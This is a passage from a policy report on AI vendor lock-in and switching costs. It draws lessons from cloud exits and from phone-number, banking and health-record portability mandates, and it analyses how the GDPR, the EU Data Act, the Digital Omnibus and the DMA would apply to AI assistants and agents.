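
The software company 37signals, which makes the project-management service Basecamp, spent $3.2 million on cloud services in 2022. In 2023 it bought about $700,000 worth of servers and moved its applications onto them in roughly six months. It said it was saving about $2 million a year without hiring more staff. When it later moved its stored files out of AWS, Amazon waived a data-transfer fee of about $250,000 under its free-exit programme. The company expects to save more than $10 million over five years.

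37signals' exit from the cloud is a best case. The company already rented space in data centres, its engineers knew how to run servers, and its workload was steady, so it got little benefit from the cloud's main advantage of adding capacity at short notice. Its co-founder also publicly advocates leaving the cloud, and companies whose exits failed have less reason to write about them.

### The argument that AI firms will bind their customers

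AI companies want the kind of customers that Microsoft and AWS have. In *Up the Stack* (2026), Narayanan and Kapur argued that AI companies will need such customers to survive.

Narayanan and Kapur start from the Bertrand paradox, a standard result in economics. If several firms sell the same thing and customers buy from the cheapest, each firm undercuts the others until the price falls to the cost of producing one more unit. They think running AI models fits this unusually well because at least three companies make models of similar quality, public benchmarks let customers compare them, the companies have similar costs, and a gateway makes it easy to switch.

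A business like that could hardly repay the investment going into it. Narayanan and Kapur start from an estimate that companies will put $4 trillion to $8 trillion into AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. To recover that money in five years at a 5% profit margin, the companies would need revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion a year. The upper figure is about a quarter of the world's annual output.

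Railways, electricity, telecoms and airlines created enormous value, but competition or regulation left little of it for the companies that built the infrastructure. Cloud providers have kept more of the value they created, partly through the egress fees, committed-spending deals and special services that the CMA examined. Enterprise software has kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades, and high switching costs are one reason.

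Narayanan and Kapur therefore expect AI companies to sell products built on top of their models, which is what they mean by moving "up the stack". They describe several ways in which such products could hold customers:

- The product accumulates a customer's documents, memory, workflows and customised tools.
- Contracts reward customers who commit to spending a certain amount or prepay.
- Google and Microsoft can include AI in software that firms already buy, so that it seems to cost nothing extra.
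- Staff lose the skill of working unaided, learn one vendor's tools, or grow attached to a model's manner.
- For work such as writing or advice, buyers can't easily judge quality, so they stay with a supplier they trust.

The extreme case is the "digital worker", an agent that joins a firm's teams and picks up knowledge nobody has written down. Narayanan and Kapur suggest that Anthropic's Claude Tag, launched in June 2026, may be the first product of this kind from a major AI company. They say such a worker "effectively cannot be fired" unless its makers build in portability. The insurer's claims agent is already partly in this position.

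They give substantial caveats. Most of the data that would lock a firm in sits in systems run by other companies, such as Salesforce and SAP, which AI companies mostly cannot reach. Open standards could keep the connecting software easy to replace. Experienced buyers will demand portability before they sign, and attempts to build marketplaces around AI products, such as OpenAI's GPT store, have so far failed or stayed small. They also acknowledge that the Bertrand model leaves out switching costs. Their claim that model switching costs are minimal fits a startup on a gateway much better than it fits Verint or the Pentagon, which both had to test and approve replacements first.

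The evidence on customers is also mixed. AI companies clearly have an incentive to lock customers in, and the launch of products such as Claude Tag supports the prediction that they will try, but it is unclear whether they will succeed. ChatGPT is already such a product, and most of the new subscribers in Egan and colleagues' records stopped paying within a year. Those subscribers were consumers, though, and Narayanan and Kapur expect lock-in among firms. Nobody has used a digital worker long enough to know how hard it is to stop using one.

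They want governments to set portability rules before customers are locked in, and they criticise competition authorities for concentrating on chips, clouds and models. That criticism is only partly fair in the UK, because the CMA's case on Microsoft's business software covers the products that office workers use, including AI assistants.

### Whether AI makes moving cheap

AI might also weaken lock-in by making it easier to switch suppliers. The CMA expects coding agents to reduce the engineering effort of switching clouds, "at least to a degree".

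Two companies have published measurements of AI-assisted migrations in their own software. Engineers at Google reported in 2025 on 39 migrations that three developers carried out over twelve months. The work was changing how programs store identification numbers across a huge body of code, which is typical of the tedious work that makes up much of a migration. The developers submitted 595 code changes, and AI wrote about 74% of them. They estimated that the work took half as long as similar migrations done by hand.

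Airbnb used AI to convert nearly 3,500 test files from one testing tool to another. Its program had a model rewrite each file, ran automatic checks and sent any errors back to the model for another attempt. It finished 75% of the files in four hours and 97% after four days of improving the prompts. Engineers corrected the rest by hand, and the whole project took six weeks instead of the year and a half Airbnb had expected. Amazon's chief executive made a larger claim in 2024, that AI had cut the typical upgrade of one of the company's Java programs from 50 days of a developer's time to a few hours, but Amazon sells the tool it used.

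These savings are probably real, though each was calculated against an estimate, not a control group. Today's models are also much stronger than the ones these companies used, so the same work should now go faster. But all three companies were changing their own code, not switching suppliers, and they had automatic checks to show whether each change had worked.

Changing supplier involves much more than rewriting code. Suppose the insurer needs four months of engineering to move its claims system and then four months of security checks. If AI halves the engineering time, as it did at Google, the move takes six months instead of eight. If AI cuts the engineering time by 90%, the move still takes 4.4 months. Only faster checks could shorten it much further, and the insurer can't control how quickly its regulator and partner hospitals work. Companies leaving VMware rewrite few programs and spend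 the time on testing, scheduling downtime, replacing backup and security tools, and retraining staff.

Suppliers also have more reason to help customers join than leave. In November 2025 Microsoft released an agent that moves systems from customers' own computers into its cloud, and the CMA expects such agents to help with switching later. Anthropic and Google likewise built their AI memory tools to import from rivals.

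If AI does make rewriting software cheap, both predictions could come true. Firms would find it easier to leave old software, but they would still be tied to an AI provider, mostly by things a coding agent can't rewrite, such as approvals, unwritten knowledge and users' trust. Narayanan and Kapur expect AI companies to build up similar things.

### What carries over to AI

Cloud and enterprise software resemble AI closely in some respects and hardly at all in others.

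| What a customer faces | Cloud and enterprise software | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moving stored data | Can be expensive with petabytes of data; the largest clouds now waive the fee for leaving | Cheap, because text is small, but the provider may not release everything it has stored |
| Differences in interface | Large, and the main complaint of cloud customers | Smaller for basic requests, larger for provider-hosted memory and agents |
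| Checking that the move worked | The same program should give the same results | A new model gives different answers, which somebody has to judge |
| Security and legal approval | Slow | Just as slow |
| Age of the product | Systems can run unchanged for many years | Providers retire models, sometimes within a year or two |
| Taking the work back | Usually means running the software oneself | May mean hiring and training people |

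The evidence on egress fees applies least well to AI. AWS normally lets any customer transfer out 100 GB a month for free, and a year of the history teacher's conversations would take up a small fraction of that. Abolishing fees for exporting chat histories would therefore do little for her, but requiring providers to hand over her stored memory might help.

AI models are easier to leave than cloud services in one way, because providers retire them often and customers get practice at switching. Many cloud customers have never moved, so they would only discover what depends on what during their first attempt. Verint has to change models about once a year, so it keeps its tests up to date and knows roughly how long the job takes. If a provider sells a finished agent and replaces the model inside it, the customer avoids this work but also loses the practice.

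When 37signals moved Basecamp to its own servers, it could tell whether the service still worked as before. The insurer could not check a new AI provider's output the same way for many of its claims, because they have no agreed right answer to compare it with.

Companies' experience with the cloud is no guide to withdrawal. 37signals could leave because it still employed people who knew how to run servers and didn't need more of them than before, whereas the insurer has lost most of its claims handlers.

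## What earlier portability mandates achieved

Customers who left a cloud company or VMware mostly had to organise the move themselves. In telephone service, banking and health care, governments have required suppliers to help customers switch, and several of those rules are old enough for economists to have measured what followed.

### Toll-free numbers in the United States

Until 1993, an American firm with a toll-free 800 number had to give it up if the firm changed its long-distance company. Local networks used the three digits after 800 to decide which company should carry the call. Firms had printed these numbers on catalogues, advertisements and business cards, so changing them was expensive. In August 1991 the federal regulator chose a new routing system that would let any company carry any 800 number, and the system started on 1 May 1993. The local phone companies, which were not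 competing for these customers, ran it.

In *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?*, Viard measured the effect of toll-free number portability using 219 contracts that AT&T offered to large businesses between 1990 and 1994. Average call prices were 4.4% lower after the change. Toll-free service made up about 31% of an average contract, so Viard estimates that toll-free prices fell by about 14%. Contracts without toll-free service did not get significantly cheaper, so a general fall in phone prices does not explain the result.

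AT&T had to charge new and existing customers the same price. The market was growing fast, which gave AT&T a reason to keep prices low and attract newcomers, but it still charged more when customers could not take their numbers to another supplier. The simulations of juice and margarine suggested that switching costs lower prices. However, AT&T had between 67% and 80% of the toll-free market, and Cabral's analysis predicts that switching costs raise prices when one supplier makes most of the sales.

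Prices on contracts with toll-free service fell by 7.8% in total, and 3.4 points of that drop came after the regulator's decision but before customers could move their numbers. The contracts ran for nearly four years on average, so a firm signing in 1992 knew it would be able to leave with its number when the contract ended. Margins also fell by about 12% more on the largest contract than on the smallest, which Viard takes as a sign that big customers had been more locked in.

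When portability began, the regulator also let customers cancel their AT&T contracts, which could have lowered prices by itself. But according to Viard, this right covered every contract of the kind he studied, including those that did not get cheaper.

### Mobile numbers

American mobile customers have been able to keep their numbers when switching carriers since 24 November 2003. The rule applied to every carrier, because a number can move only if the old carrier releases it and the new one accepts it. The carriers coordinated through a central database, and a transfer usually took two or three hours.

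Park's *The economic impact of wireless number portability* (2011) found that prices fell by 0.97% on plans with the fewest minutes, 4.84% on medium plans and 6.81% on the largest. An earlier version suggested that carriers had been charging more to groups with high switching costs. *Reducing Switching Costs to Promote Competition* (Chen, Syed Shah and Zhu, 2025) estimated an average fall of 5.4%, or 2.1% excluding the months at either end of the period. The two studies used similar price records, so they are not independent. The portability rule took effect nationwide on one day, which left no group of customers without portability for comparison, so something else may have caused part of the fall.

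Chen, Syed Shah and Zhu also found that AT&T, which had the worst network ratings in their data, and Verizon, which had the best, cut prices by almost the same amount. Verizon's average market share in the cities studied rose by 1.3 percentage points, while AT&T's fell by 4.2. Some people had apparently put up with a worse network to keep their number. However, AT&T's customer-records software broke down during the same weeks, which may explain part of its loss. The AI usage records contain no comparable evidence of lock-in.

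Hong Kong had introduced the same right in March 1999. According to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Mobile Number Portability in Hong Kong*, the customer applied to the new operator, which sent the details to the old one for checking. The old operator then ended its service and could not charge for releasing the number. The process normally took one or two days. RCR Wireless' *MNP carrier-switching less than expected* reports that on the scheme's second day more than a third of the customers due to move were still with their old operators. The regulator summoned all six operators and told them that a blurred fax was no reason to reject an application. In the first month 88,116 customers moved, about 91% of those who applied.

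*Price Competition with Reduced Consumer Switching Costs* (Shi, Chiang and Rhee, 2006) combines a model of this market with evidence from Hong Kong. It finds that portability pushed prices down but could speed up concentration instead of helping small operators grow. Operators charged less for calls within their own network. Suppose those calls cost 10 cents a minute, calls to the other network cost 20, and the two networks have 60% and 40% of subscribers. Someone who calls people at random then pays an average of 14 cents a minute on the large network and 16 on the small one. Many customers of the small network stay anyway if switching means losing their phone number. Once they can keep it, they have a reason to join the large network.

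### How much the deadline mattered

Countries set very different time limits for moving a number. In *Measuring the effects of mobile number portability on service prices*, Lyons (2010) used data from 30 countries from 1999 to 2006 to test whether speed affected prices. Where operators had to move a number within five days, average revenue per minute fell by about 8–9% at first and by 12–15% in the long run, and the effect took about a year to appear. Where the limit was longer (for example, 30 days in France), Lyons found no significant effect.

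Lyons chose the five-day line because it split the sample roughly in half, so the finding does not mean that a six-day transfer is useless. Governments that set tight limits may also have promoted competition in other ways. Still, British experience supports the general point. When a transfer took 25 days on average, only 12% of residential customers who changed operator kept their number, as did about half of business customers. After the wait fell to five days, those shares rose to 18% and 80%.

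Cho, Ferreira and Telang (2013), in *The Impact of Mobile Number Portability on Price, Competition and Consumer Welfare*, estimated that portability lowered prices by at least 4.15% across 15 EU countries. But a study cited by Lyons found that although portability cut switching costs in South Korea by more than 35%, prices there kept falling at about the same rate as before.

Phone customers gained even though number portability removed only one of their switching costs. In the American data, nearly every plan still required a one- or two-year contract, with a cancellation fee of about $170.

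### Bank accounts in the UK

The UK's Current Account Switch Service, launched in September 2013, also makes the new provider responsible for the switch. The customer applies to the new bank and agrees a date. Within seven working days, the service moves the balance and regular payments and closes the old account. The switch is guaranteed against errors. Because the account number changes, the service forwards payments sent to the old account for 36 months.

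Britain's Current Account Switch Service works reliably, but it has not made switching common. Retail Banker International reports that 99.2% of switches in late 2025 finished within seven days. The FCA's *Making current account switching easier* (2015), a review by Britain's financial regulator, found that switching rose by 22% in the first year, to 1.2 million, and then fell back. The service recorded 1.054 million switches in 2025, about 2% of account holders (Current Account Switch Service, 2026). Numbers have since recovered. Pay.UK, which operates the service, reported 608,528 switches for the first half of 2026 in *Current Account Switch Service reports 39% year-on-year rise in H1 switching* (2026) and 411,384 for the next three months in *Current Account Switch Service records highest quarter of switching since 2023* (2026). The total for the year to September was about 1.37 million,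 not much more than in the first year.

The CMA's *Strategic review of markets remedies* (2026) gives higher figures for personal customers, about 3% a year in 2016 and 6% now. These come from a survey and probably include people who changed banks without using the service. The rate among small businesses fell from about 4% to 3%. The operator argued in *Pay.UK response to CMA strategic review of markets remedies* (2026) that the service was mature enough for the CMA to lift the detailed rules governing it. The CMA provisionally decided in August to keep them because switching remained low.

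The FCA found that inertia was the main barrier to switching. Many people had no reason to think about their bank, or had grown comfortable with it. Shortening the process from seven days to five would have made hardly any difference to their interest, and they most feared a mistake. This finding and Lyons's result can both be true because they measure different things. Lyons measured prices, which can fall because suppliers are afraid of losing customers, even if few customers leave. The British reviews mostly counted switches, which would not show whether the service has led banks to treat customers better in order to keep them.

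Britain also considered letting people keep their account numbers when they switched banks. Finextra's *FCA examines move to full bank account portability* put the cost at up to £5 billion, compared with about $750 million for the switching service. By 2016 the estimate had reached £10 billion, according to City A.M.'s *CMA puts plans for changes to account switching*, and the CMA set the idea aside. Even with portable numbers, some things would have needed separate arrangements, such as regular payments charged to a debit card.

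### Open banking

Open banking rules help customers who stay with their bank. They require a bank to let another firm read a customer's transactions if the customer agrees. In Britain the CMA made the largest banks build a standard connection for this, so a budgeting app or a lender can collect the data without the customer having to download it.

Babina, Bahaj, Buchak and colleagues (2024), in *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry*, counted 49 countries with open banking policies and found that venture capital investment in financial technology companies rose by roughly half after the policies began. Countries where people already trusted such companies were more likely to adopt a policy, so part of the rise might have happened anyway. Investment is also only an early sign of entry, since a company can raise money and still fail to win customers from the banks.

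In British records from the same study, small firms used open banking to start borrowing from new lenders. However, Babina and colleagues' model suggests that when lenders can see most applicants' accounts, people who prefer not to share theirs may pay more for credit.

### Health records in the United States

American hospitals keep patients' records in software from a few large vendors. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 banned "information blocking", or practices that unreasonably interfere with access to electronic health records, and set penalties of up to $1 million per violation for software vendors. Federal rules also gave certified vendors until the end of 2023 to provide a way to export all the records they hold, either for one patient or for every patient at once. The export for every patient is mainly for hospitals that want to change vendors.

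A vendor may export in its own format as long as it publishes a description of that format. The hospital and its new vendor then have to convert the data, and the rules set no deadline for the new system to be running. The hospital also has to retrain its doctors and nurses and rebuild its procedures, which can take years.

Nobody seems to have isolated the effect of the rules on hospitals' choice of vendor. The market has become more concentrated since the rules began. According to the research firm KLAS, the share of acute-care hospitals using Epic, the largest vendor, rose from about 36% in 2022 to 42% in 2024. Many hospitals may simply prefer Epic and might have moved to it without the rules. Hospitals also tend to find it easier to exchange records with others on the same system, which gives the largest vendor an advantage like the one Hong Kong's big networks had.

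### How portability can strengthen the incumbent

Lam and Liu (2020), in *Does Data Portability Facilitate Entry?*, found another way a portability rule can backfire. They studied the right to data portability in the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, using a model in which users decide how much data to give an established service before a newcomer arrives. Portability lets users take their own data to the newcomer. Because they know this in advance, they worry less about becoming tied to the established service and give it more data. What the service learns from all users' combined data stays with it when they leave.

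Suppose each user gives a service 10 units of data. Without portability, leaving costs the user £1 of value per unit, or £10. Pooling everyone's data also makes the service better by 50p per unit, or £5, so a newcomer must be £15 better in other respects to win the user. Portability removes the £10 loss. If users now give 20 units, pooling is worth £10 and the newcomer needs to be only £10 better. If they give 40 units, pooling is worth £20, and entry is harder than it was without the rule. In this example, the rule makes entry harder if users more than triple the data they share.

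It is unknown whether AI users would share that much more. If they did, an established provider might offer portability voluntarily, contrary to Chen, Qin and Lin's result, and strengthen its position by doing so.

### What AI could copy

The portability rules that lowered prices applied to simple, standard items that were transferred quickly. Health-record rules cover the most complicated data and left customers to do most of the work.

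| Rule | What moves | Who does the work | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US toll-free numbers | The number | Local phone companies | None needed after the change in routing |
| Mobile numbers | The number | Both operators, at the new one's request | From hours to 30 days |
| UK bank switching | Payments and balance | The new bank and a central service | Seven working days |
| Open banking | A copy of transaction data | The bank, through a standard connection | Immediate access |
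| US health records | All electronic records | The old vendor exports; the hospital and new vendor convert | None for the whole move |

The history teacher's conversations could meet most of these conditions, since they are text and a common format for them exists. Her assistant's notes about her are harder to standardise, though Goyal and Ray's tests suggest that a fixed form would work. Under a rule like open banking's, she could permit the new assistant to collect everything from the old one instead of transferring it herself. The files are small, so a one-day deadline would be reasonable.

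A user can check that her phone number has transferred by calling it, but she cannot tell whether her old AI service has left something out of a transfer. A guarantee like the one banks give would require the old provider to list what it stores about her, including its own inferences.

A consumer might never use a portability right. Most bank customers don't switch, although the switching service is free and reliable. AI users are less settled, since four in five of those in Zou's survey had tried a second assistant. The phone studies suggest that a portability rule could still help people who stay, if providers respond by improving their terms. But the gains in those studies went mainly to heavy users, so a consumer on a cheap plan may notice little.

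The travel insurer could move some parts of its claims agent in the same way. Past decisions and written instructions are text, and MCP already covers many of the connections to its databases. The address to which its software sends requests is like a phone number, and a model gateway lets the insurer keep that address while changing the model behind it. There is no equivalent way to move a fine-tuned model.

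Unlike a phone company, the new supplier could not run the whole transfer for the insurer, because the insurer's staff have to decide whether the new system judges claims well enough and its security team has to approve it. If the engineering and checks take eight months, a rule requiring the old provider to hand over the data within five days would barely shorten the move. A longer period of continued service would help more. British banks forward payments for three years after a customer has left, and the Dutch roads agency had to go to court to get continued support from Broadcom. A rule could similarly require an AI provider to keep a model running at the old price until a departing customer had finished its tests.

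Such a rule would not stop the largest provider from gaining. Easier switching may bring customers to it if a firm's agents work better with partners' agents from the same company, or if an assistant works better because the same company runs the user's e-mail. Hong Kong's regulator could have weakened this kind of advantage among phone operators by making them charge the same for calls to every network. The equivalent for AI would be interoperability, which would let a small provider's agent use the same e-mail and reach the same partners.

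None of these mandates had to help people do without the service. Customers who switch phone companies or banks still have a phone or a bank account. Portable records would not replace the insurer's missing claims handlers.

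## Which portability and interoperability rules reach AI systems

A user who wants to leave an AI service mostly has to rely on general laws about personal data, cloud computing and large platforms, whereas governments have written specific portability rules for phone numbers and bank accounts. The EU's laws go furthest, though lawyers disagree about how far some of them apply to AI.

### Personal data under the GDPR

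Article 20 of the GDPR, which took effect in 2018, entitles people to receive a machine-readable copy of the personal data they provided to a company and pass it to another company. They can have the first company send the data directly if that is technically feasible. The right covers data that a company processes automatically, either with the person's consent or under a contract with them. The company normally has a month to comply.

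Only individuals have this right, so the history teacher could use it, but the travel insurer could not use it to recover its claims records. If the teacher lives in Britain, the UK's version of the GDPR gives her the same right.

How much she would receive depends on what counts as data she "provided". In guidance revised in 2017, European data protection authorities counted what a person types or uploads and what a company records while the person uses the service, such as a search history or the heart rate from a fitness tracker. They excluded anything the company works out from those data, such as a credit score. Article 15 gives people a separate right to a copy of all the personal data a company holds on them, including data it has worked out.

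| What the assistant holds about the teacher | Right to move it (Article 20) | Right to a copy (Article 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Her messages and uploaded files | Yes | Yes |
| A fact she asked it to remember, such as her exam board | Yes | Yes |
| The dates and times of her conversations | Yes | Yes |
| Its replies | Unclear | Where they concern her |
| A note based on her comments, such as "dislikes bullet points" | Unclear | Yes |
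| A guess, such as "worried about money" | No | Yes |

The note about bullet points repeats something the teacher told the assistant, which suggests that she provided it. But the service chose whether to record it and how to word it, so it also looks like a conclusion. No court seems to have settled which it is. The distinction may matter less for AI than for other services, because an assistant can read notes in almost any form. If the teacher got a copy of her notes under Article 15, she could paste them into a new assistant.

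Companies don't have to publish how many Article 20 requests they receive, and there seems to be no reliable count. In 2021 Emmanuel Syrmoudis and colleagues examined 182 online services and found that the most popular ones exported more data, and accepted more imports, than their smaller competitors. The researchers had expected large companies to release as little as possible. Their explanation was that data can't be sent directly between services, so large companies lose few customers by exporting more of it.

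*LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) suggests another reason why exports have had little effect. Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta all let users download their data, but a download can contain gigabytes of files that an ordinary person cannot interpret.

### Switching under the Data Act

The EU's Data Act gives firms rights as well as people. Its switching rules have applied since September 2025 to providers with customers in the EU, wherever the provider is. They cover consumers too, and the law firm Travers Smith's *The Data Act's changes to cloud services contracts* notes that they make no exception for small providers. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VI* reproduces the rules, under which a customer leaves in stages:

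1. The customer gives notice. The contract cannot require more than two months.
2. A transition period of up to 30 days follows. The provider must keep the service running, give reasonable help with the move and keep the data secure. If it cannot technically finish in 30 days, it must justify this within 14 working days of the request and propose a period of no more than seven months.
3. The customer then has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data, after which the provider must erase it.

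The customer may also extend the transition once, for as long as it considers appropriate, and the contract continues during the extension. According to the German law firm Heuking (2026), 30 days is realistic only for simple services. An EU insurer that needed eight months for engineering and security checks could extend the transition to that length and keep its old system throughout. The extension would probably not help if the contract lets the provider retire the model during those months, and it does not protect against a government order.

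Until 12 January 2027, a provider may charge a departing customer no more than the move costs the provider. After that date, it may not charge for the move. Providers may still charge ordinary fees and early termination penalties, and they may charge up to cost for moving data between two services that a customer uses side by side. The end of switching charges will change little for AI users, because their records are small.

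The Act also sets a standard of functional equivalence, under which the new service should deliver "a materially comparable outcome in response to the same input" after the move, for the features it shares with the old one. Only providers of basic infrastructure, such as rented servers, have to take all reasonable measures to help customers reach this standard. A firm that runs an open-weight model on rented servers could benefit, because the model should behave in much the same way on another company's machines.

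Providers of software services have lighter duties. They must offer open interfaces free of charge and, where no official standard exists, export the customer's data in a machine-readable format. They don't have to reveal trade secrets. According to Orrick's *The Updated EU Data Act FAQs* (2025), the Commission's FAQ says the old provider need not help rebuild the service at the new one. If the insurer moved from Claude to Gemini, neither Anthropic nor Google would have to make Gemini decide claims as Claude did.

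### Whether a model sold by API counts

An AI customer has these rights only if the AI service is a "data processing service". The definition on EUR-Lex covers digital services that give customers on-demand access over a network to a shared pool of computing resources. The resources must scale up and down with demand, and customers must be able to start and stop using them with little effort from the provider.

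A model API seems to fit, because a customer obtains an access key, sends as many requests as it needs to machines shared with other customers, and pays by the token. Gauci, a Maltese lawyer, argues that a model sold this way is legally similar to a cloud service, although many AI providers assume that the Act barely affects them. In his view, the legal treatment depends on what a system does and how its maker sells it.

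France Digitale, which represents start-ups, argues instead in *Data Act What impact on European SaaS startups and scaleups* (2025) that companies selling software by subscription are not cloud providers and should remain outside the Act. An AI company could similarly claim that its customers buy answers and have no access to computing resources. But the Act's explanatory recitals list software sold as a service among the usual kinds of data processing service, so Gauci's reading is more likely. No court seems to have ruled on the question, and the Commission's answers would not settle it, because the European Commission (2026) describes them as not authoritative.

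If the Act applies, it covers more data than Article 20 of the GDPR. Customers can export the "input and output data, including metadata" that their use generates directly or indirectly, apart from the provider's trade secrets and intellectual property. The assistant's replies are output data, so a teacher in the EU could export them, even from a free account. Notes the service wrote about her would probably count too, unless the provider could show that they revealed a trade secret.

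### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. For the switching rules, the law firm Taylor Wessing describes two exemptions, neither of which covers basic infrastructure:

- Custom-made services would be exempt if the customer signed the contract before 12 September 2025.
- Services from small and medium-sized companies, and from somewhat larger ones known as small mid-caps, would also be exempt, again only under contracts signed before that date.

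Both groups would still have to stop charging for switching. The Act currently exempts custom-built services from only some of the duties, and only if the provider doesn't sell them at scale from a catalogue.

The legal affairs committee's draft opinion (European Parliament, 2026) accepts that small providers need some relief but warns that broad exemptions could weaken portability rights and leave customers with different rules for different services. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) says that a draft from two other committees would add provisions on overseeing the Data Act.

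On 21 October 2026, the member states' governments agreed on their position, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Before any amendments become law, Parliament must settle its own position, which it expects to do in February 2027 according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), and the two institutions must then negotiate with the Commission. The ban on switching charges will therefore take effect before the amendments can.

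The Omnibus could also affect the right to data portability in Article 20 of the GDPR, which covers only data that a company processes under consent or a contract. The governments want the GDPR to state that companies may process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of a "legitimate interest", without asking for consent. If a provider relied on legitimate interest to keep notes about its users, those notes could fall outside the right. The chats themselves would probably still be covered, since a provider needs them to deliver the service in its contract. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the governments want to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data.

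### The Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies only to "gatekeepers", large companies that the Commission designates for particular services. Users of a designated service can export the data they provided or generated by using it, for free and, if they wish, continuously and in real time. Business customers have a similar right to data from their own use and their customers' use. A gatekeeper that controls an operating system must give rival products the same access to a device's features as its own products have. The largest messaging services must connect to smaller ones on request.

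Real-time access would let a new assistant collect the teacher's data directly from the old one, but the Commission does not appear to have designated any AI assistant under the DMA. It could, because the DMA's list of services includes virtual assistants, defined as software that handles a user's requests and gives access to other services. That definition increasingly fits ChatGPT and Gemini.

The DMA already affects AI assistants through phones. Apple's and Google's mobile operating systems are designated, and in January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify what Google must do to give rivals access to the Android features that Gemini uses. Such access would help someone use a different assistant on the same phone, but it would not transfer the old assistant's memory.

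The DMA also covers cloud services. In November 2025 the Commission opened two investigations into whether to designate Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, and a third into whether the DMA's duties suit cloud computing. In June 2026 it took the preliminary view that both services should be designated, although neither meets the DMA's usual numerical thresholds. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) cites lock-in, high switching costs and many years of market leadership. It also cites AI, because customers now often choose a cloud for its AI tools, and the two companies seem to keep much of the extra demand that AI creates.

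In October, *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission had drafted a decision to designate the two cloud services as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act. The Commission does not seem to have announced the decision by early December. Amazon and Microsoft would have six months to comply after designation, so customers would see little change before mid-2027. It is unclear whether the designation would include the AI models that the two companies sell through their clouds.

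If it did, the main gain for business customers might be enforcement, since the Data Act already gives them many of the same rights. National authorities enforce the Data Act, and each member state sets the penalties, whereas the Commission enforces the DMA and can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Wang and colleagues note that the Commission fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 for breaking a different DMA rule, which limits how gatekeepers combine personal data.

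### Rules outside the EU

American states have no equivalent of the Data Act's switching rules, but about twenty have general privacy laws, most of which let people obtain their data in a portable form. These laws differ on inferred data. Virginia's right to a portable copy covers data the person provided. California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that a company must also disclose, on request, the inferences it has drawn about a person, though not how it drew them. A Californian could therefore require an AI provider to disclose what its assistant has inferred about them.

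Utah's Digital Choice Act requires social media companies to let users move their data and to connect with other services. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers create schemes like open banking for other industries, but they do not seem to have proposed one for AI assistants. China's personal information law includes a right to transfer data to another company, subject to conditions the government sets.

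### Moving a customer-service agent

A hypothetical Dutch furniture retailer uses an agent, hosted by its AI provider, to answer customers' delivery questions and approve small refunds. The retailer signed a two-year contract in March 2026 and now wants to move the agent to a rival. If it gives the maximum two months' notice on 1 February 2027, the transition begins on 1 April and ends on 1 May, unless the retailer extends it. The provider must keep the data available until at least 31 May and cannot charge for the move, but it could still demand a proportionate penalty for ending the contract early.

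The table assumes that the Data Act covers the agent. The retailer can't use Article 20 of the GDPR because the retailer is a company. The DMA would help only if the agent ran on a designated cloud service.

| Asset | What the Data Act gives the retailer | What the retailer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Records and chat logs | An export of questions, answers and related data | Convert them for the new system |
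| Memory | Probably the agent's notes about customers, unless they reveal trade secrets | Check the notes and load them |
| Prompts | A copy of any that the provider stores | Test them with the new model and rewrite some |
| Tool connections and agents | Free access to the provider's interfaces for the move | Reconnect its software and replace the provider's own tools |
| Fine-tuned model | The retailer's training data, but probably not the model | Fine-tune a new model |
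| Security approvals and contracts | A way out of the old contract, and a published statement of which country's law governs the provider's servers | Approve the new provider and negotiate terms |
| Staff habits and skills | Nothing | Retrain staff |

The agent's memory could produce the most disputes. Suppose the agent has noted that a customer "accepts store credit if offered early". The provider could call this note part of how its product works, but the retailer's use of the agent generated it, so it looks like exportable data. A provider that wants to withhold such notes has to list the exempt categories in the contract, where the retailer can see before signing which notes it might lose. The exemption must not impede or delay the move.

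The fine-tuned model is harder to claim because fine-tuning adjusts the provider's own model, and the Act does not require a provider to hand over trade secrets or assets protected by intellectual property law. Even if the retailer received the adjustments, they would not work without the original model. A retailer that had fine-tuned an open-weight model on rented servers would already have all the files.

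The same exports would help if the retailer decided to have people answer its customers again. The Act covers moves to the retailer's own computers, and new staff could read the old conversations and instructions there. It does not cover recruiting or training those staff.

Most of the remaining work is testing prompts, rebuilding connections and approving the new supplier, so the extended transition may help the retailer more than the export does.

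### Objections to stronger rules

A portability right creates a security risk. Anyone who breaks into the teacher's account could download a year of private conversations in one file, including what she wrote about her father without his consent. An imported archive could also contain instructions planted to mislead the new assistant. But the main assistants already offer exports, so most of this risk exists without a new rule. A rule could reduce it by requiring a second identity check, a short delay and an alert to the account holder. Direct transfers would need more care, because a fraudulent service could ask for people's data. British open banking deals with this by letting only authorised firms connect, and a rule for AI memory could do the same.

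Others worry that a mandatory format would freeze a technology that is still changing. This is a reasonable objection to requiring every assistant to store memory the same way, because the fixed form that transferred well in Goyal and Ray's tests might not suit other users' conversations. The Data Act mostly avoids the problem by letting providers choose a format until an official standard exists, and then giving them at least a year to adopt it.

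That flexibility leaves customers to convert the data themselves, as American hospitals do with health records. Leaving standards to the industry has not worked especially well either. According to the Data Act's recitals, the EU turned to binding rules because providers made little use of voluntary codes on cloud switching.

The best argument for the Omnibus exemptions is that compliance costs small companies more per customer. A start-up with forty customers also does little harm to competition if those customers find it hard to leave. But headcount is a poor measure of how many people depend on an AI company. If a vendor with 300 employees ran customer service for hundreds of retailers, those that signed before 12 September 2025 would lose most of their switching rights. Retailers that signed later would keep theirs, so the exemption would matter less as the old contracts ended. A narrower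 exemption could excuse small providers from building special interfaces but still require them to export data and keep the service running while a customer switches.

### Whether AI agents make mandates unnecessary

AI might solve the problem without new rules. Marro and Torr (2026) argue in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* that agents will make interoperability cheap and nearly unavoidable.

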